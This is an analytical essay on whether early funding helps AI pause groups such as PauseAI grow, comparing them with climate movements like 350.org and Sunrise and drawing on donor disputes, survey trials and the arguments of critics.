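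Some of these entries could change. Nobody has established who paid for Step It Up, and evidence of an early donor would move 350.org toward the middle of the table. Extinction Rebellion's first funding is equally unclear.

The evidence that donors steer movements toward moderation is mixed. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) examined grants to US environmental groups from 1961 to 2000. Foundations favored older groups with mainstream views that avoided protest. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients, and a third of those had been leading recipients for over five decades. These findings are better evidence of whom donors choose than of whether grants change the groups that receive them, because a cautious group may have been cautious before it was funded. 350.org became more confrontational after it began taking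 foundation money, and the Climate Emergency Fund pays only for disruption and work that supports it. Sunrise did come to resemble an ordinary nonprofit as its grants grew, but its founders blamed their own management choices as well as the money.

A more serious problem is that all seven groups succeeded well enough for people to write about them. A group that won a seed grant, hired two organizers and closed within a year would leave little record except a line on a foundation's tax return. Groups that drew a crowd but never found a donor are also missing. The table therefore cannot show how often seed grants lead to growth. The 136 organizations that the Climate Emergency Fund supported between 2022 and 2025 would be a better sample if someone followed up all of them, including those that failed.

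PauseAI UK's protest turnout grew from fewer than 50 people to about 1,000 after the chapter gained paid staff, which is consistent with the resource theory. However, AI was also in the news far more in 2026, and the biggest march took place after PauseAI's known funding was due to run out. Protests in San Francisco that fall stayed tiny.

### Memberships, science and local targets

Early climate campaigns could draw on the memberships of environmental groups and on campus networks, which the pause groups lack. This may matter more than any difference in budgets, because concern alone poorly predicts who turns up. PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* cites a 1986 study by Doug McAdam of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed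 from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and some experience of organizing.

PauseAI takes this as a reason to invest in local groups, where people can make such friends. It is also a reason to expect slow growth at first, because a movement that spreads through friendships starts with only a few members. Recruiting through existing organizations, such as unions, churches or climate groups, would be faster. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026, has recruited two unions with about 1,000 members each.

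Climate campaigners could also point to a scientific consensus. Well-known AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of catastrophe, but other researchers disagree, and some critics of PauseAI think it is therefore too early to copy climate protest. The climate record suggests that consensus is less useful for recruiting than these critics suppose. Governments created an international panel to assess climate science in 1988, but Americans did not hold 1,400 climate rallies until 2007. The issue also divided the political parties despite agreement among scientists. Consensus probably helps more once officials are ready to act and need to defend a decision.

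The lack of local targets is a greater handicap for AI pause campaigners. Beyond Coal could fight one plant at a time, and each closure reduced pollution whatever happened elsewhere. A pause is harder to win piecemeal, because a victory in one city or state would do little by itself to slow development of the most advanced systems.

Local AI campaigns exist. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had wrongly identified, and credits activists who rallied around his case with forcing cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020. Still, city councils did act on a concrete use of AI that they had the power to stop. The article, by an author from Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, calls such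 efforts "disparate and localized" and says they have not yet joined into a larger movement.

Data centers are AI's closest equivalent to coal plants. They are large, local and often unpopular, and they need permits. But someone who objects to a data center's water use may be satisfied if the company builds it in another county. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem, and gave water use as an example. PauseAI tries to keep some distance from general anti-AI feeling for similar reasons, although this means losing some of the easiest recruits.

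### Visible harm and time

People who had lived through a flood or a heat wave could connect climate change to something they had seen, but nobody has seen an AI system cause human extinction. Some skeptics think that risk is too abstract to get people to protest. Social Change Lab tested part of this idea in March 2026, in a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the trial measured how willing they were to act on each. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that other research by the same group found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

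The trial was large and randomized, which makes it better evidence than an ordinary poll. But it measured what people said they would do after reading a text, and most people who say they would act never do. It also cannot show how a friend's invitation or a frightening event would change their answers.

McCarthy and Zald partly answer the skeptics by citing research by the sociologist William Gamson, which suggests that groups campaigning on behalf of other people succeed about as often as groups campaigning for themselves. PauseAI still expects to grow faster once people see AI risk more as a threat to their own lives and less as a cause for the sake of future generations.

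The shorter timeline may be the hardest difference for AI pause activists to overcome. American foundations made their first climate grants in 1984, and Congress passed its large climate law in 2022. PauseAI's plan requires a critical mass within two to three years. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which he says changed public opinion very quickly. But as Transformer notes, abolitionists formed their committee in 1787, won a ban on the slave trade in 1807, and needed about three more decades to end slavery.

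Movements sometimes grow much faster. Sunrise became nationally famous within 19 months of its launch. PauseAI hopes for a similar surge after some alarming event, and has built a rapid-response system for one. It has used the system once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Volunteers said the message helped them understand and explain the news, but PauseAI reports no jump in membership from it. A short timetable makes early money more valuable if training takes a year or two to pay off, but worthless if it takes ten.

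### Why large donors have held back

Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has accused Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of giving her the runaround when she was raising money because it wants Anthropic to win. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of the funder's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, one of the funder's founders, later went to work there. These ties are a legitimate reason for suspicion, but they do not show why Coefficient Giving acted as it did, and it does not seem to have explained its reasons publicly. A funder may turn down a group because it opposes the group's aims, but also because it doubts the group's methods or finds its proposal slightly weaker than others.

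Foundations also have general reasons for avoiding grassroots groups. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors leery of supporting grassroots organizing need to rethink how they evaluate* points out that many foundations require legal registration, which loose networks often lack, and that most of their decision-makers come from law, advocacy or philanthropy. They may therefore prefer familiar work. These reasons cannot fully explain Coefficient Giving's case, because it has supported organizing for at least one other cause through its grants to Momentum and the Ayni Institute.

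Elmore said PauseAI US was not especially "challenged" at fundraising for its age, and did not claim that the episode had crippled it. She named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its many donors, and thought the group was healthier for not depending on the usual sources. Its development director, Alvaro Cuba, counts three employees, including himself, and quotes a description of its budget as a "shoestring".

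Some people who want AI development to stop or slow also object to Elmore's conduct. She publicly criticizes individuals who work at AI companies or cooperate with them. In the discussion under PauseAI's 2026 appeal, one target of that criticism called the attacks unwarranted and personal, and refused to give to PauseAI US while she was associated with it, or to PauseAI Global while it shared the name. Cuba defended her for confronting people with the view that working at or with AI companies is morally wrong. Another reader was more inclined to donate after looking through her posts, partly because the group seemed unlikely to receive much money from Anthropic's staff. Her confrontational style evidently repels some donors and attracts others, but there are too few examples to say which effect is larger.

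Climate groups faced such conflicts less often. After giving up gas industry money, the Sierra Club could turn to Bloomberg, whose fortune came from financial data. The problem could grow for pause groups if AI companies' employees and investors become the main new donors to AI safety. These donors would have a financial reason, as well as a cultural one, to channel money to milder groups.

### Whether PauseAI lacks money or demand

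PauseAI's best argument concerns politicians who already agree with it, like the member of the European Parliament who wanted more public support. A better briefing would change nothing for them. They need to hear from voters, and most voters who worry about AI have never written to anyone about it. The organization says it is limited by funding rather than demand, and cites the roughly 200 people who apply to volunteer each month. It also argues that the work has to start early, because an organization that begins hiring after a crisis will miss the short period when politicians are willing to act.

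The appeal contains some evidence against this argument too. A few chapters already have enough capacity for their newcomers, so a lack of money is not holding back every chapter. PauseAI had no way to count participation until it introduced a tool for emailing politicians in 2026, and it has not published how many applicants are still active after, say, six months. That number would be a better test of whether demand is real than the number of applications. The appeal also concedes that governments agreed earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong public constituency. It argues that campaigners must apply more pressure this time because companies and governments have far more to gain from advanced AI than they did from cloning. This is plausible, but the same incentives would also make governments harder to influence.

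The policy writer Anton Leicht opposes building a movement at all. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he warned that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". He argued that safety groups might start a movement with a precise demand but would not control it once it was large. Members would bring other complaints, politicians would respond to the simplest ones, and the result could be bad laws that use up the public's willingness to regulate. Serious policy organizations would also suffer from being associated with people whom officials regard as cranks.

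Leicht's objection is narrower than the title suggests. *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood ;-)*, a comment that appears to be his own reply to a critic, calls democratic engagement with AI "clearly important" and opposes only "building and incubating" it strategically. If opponents can show that donors planned a movement, even its sincere members lose credibility. The history of climate groups supports this concern, since critics of 350.org used its Rockefeller grants against it for years, even though its volunteers came first. A pause group that took a large grant before it had many members would be easier to attack.

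If Leicht is right, early funding carries a risk that the resource theory ignores. But concern about AI is rising whether or not safety groups organize it, and PauseAI argues that if they don't, people will turn to more hostile outlets. PauseAI's rules bind its own chapters to a common set of positions, but would not stop a political party or a rival campaign from taking up the issue in a cruder form.

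Social Change Lab's work falls between the two sides. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?*, put civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1% of global AI funding. That supports PauseAI's complaint only weakly, because any advocacy budget looks tiny beside what companies spend on AI. The report also found that the groups are concentrated in rich countries and divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. A grant can pay for a new chapter in Asia, but it is much less likely to persuade a striking screenwriter and an AI safety researcher to support the same law.

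Rogers told Transformer that climate activists tolerate many disagreements because they share one aim, to slow and reverse warming. She doubted that AI groups could easily agree on a shared aim of their own, but thought regular meetings might help. She also thought many experts underestimate the public's ability to follow a complicated subject. The February march in London gives that last view some support, since the call to march reached beyond the usual specialists. Transformer's reporter found that people there had not been following that week's news about Anthropic and the Pentagon.

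Taken with the group's trial, this suggests that demand depends on the message. Many people may be willing to act on jobs or weapons, and far fewer on extinction. If so, the same grant would produce crowds of very different sizes depending on the issue organizers chose. PauseAI has begun to adapt with its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with employment and moves on to catastrophe. In France, the campaign brought in six partner organizations, included simultaneous demonstrations in three cities, and generated an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. PauseAI has not reported how many of the people who came because of their jobs went on to campaign for a pause.
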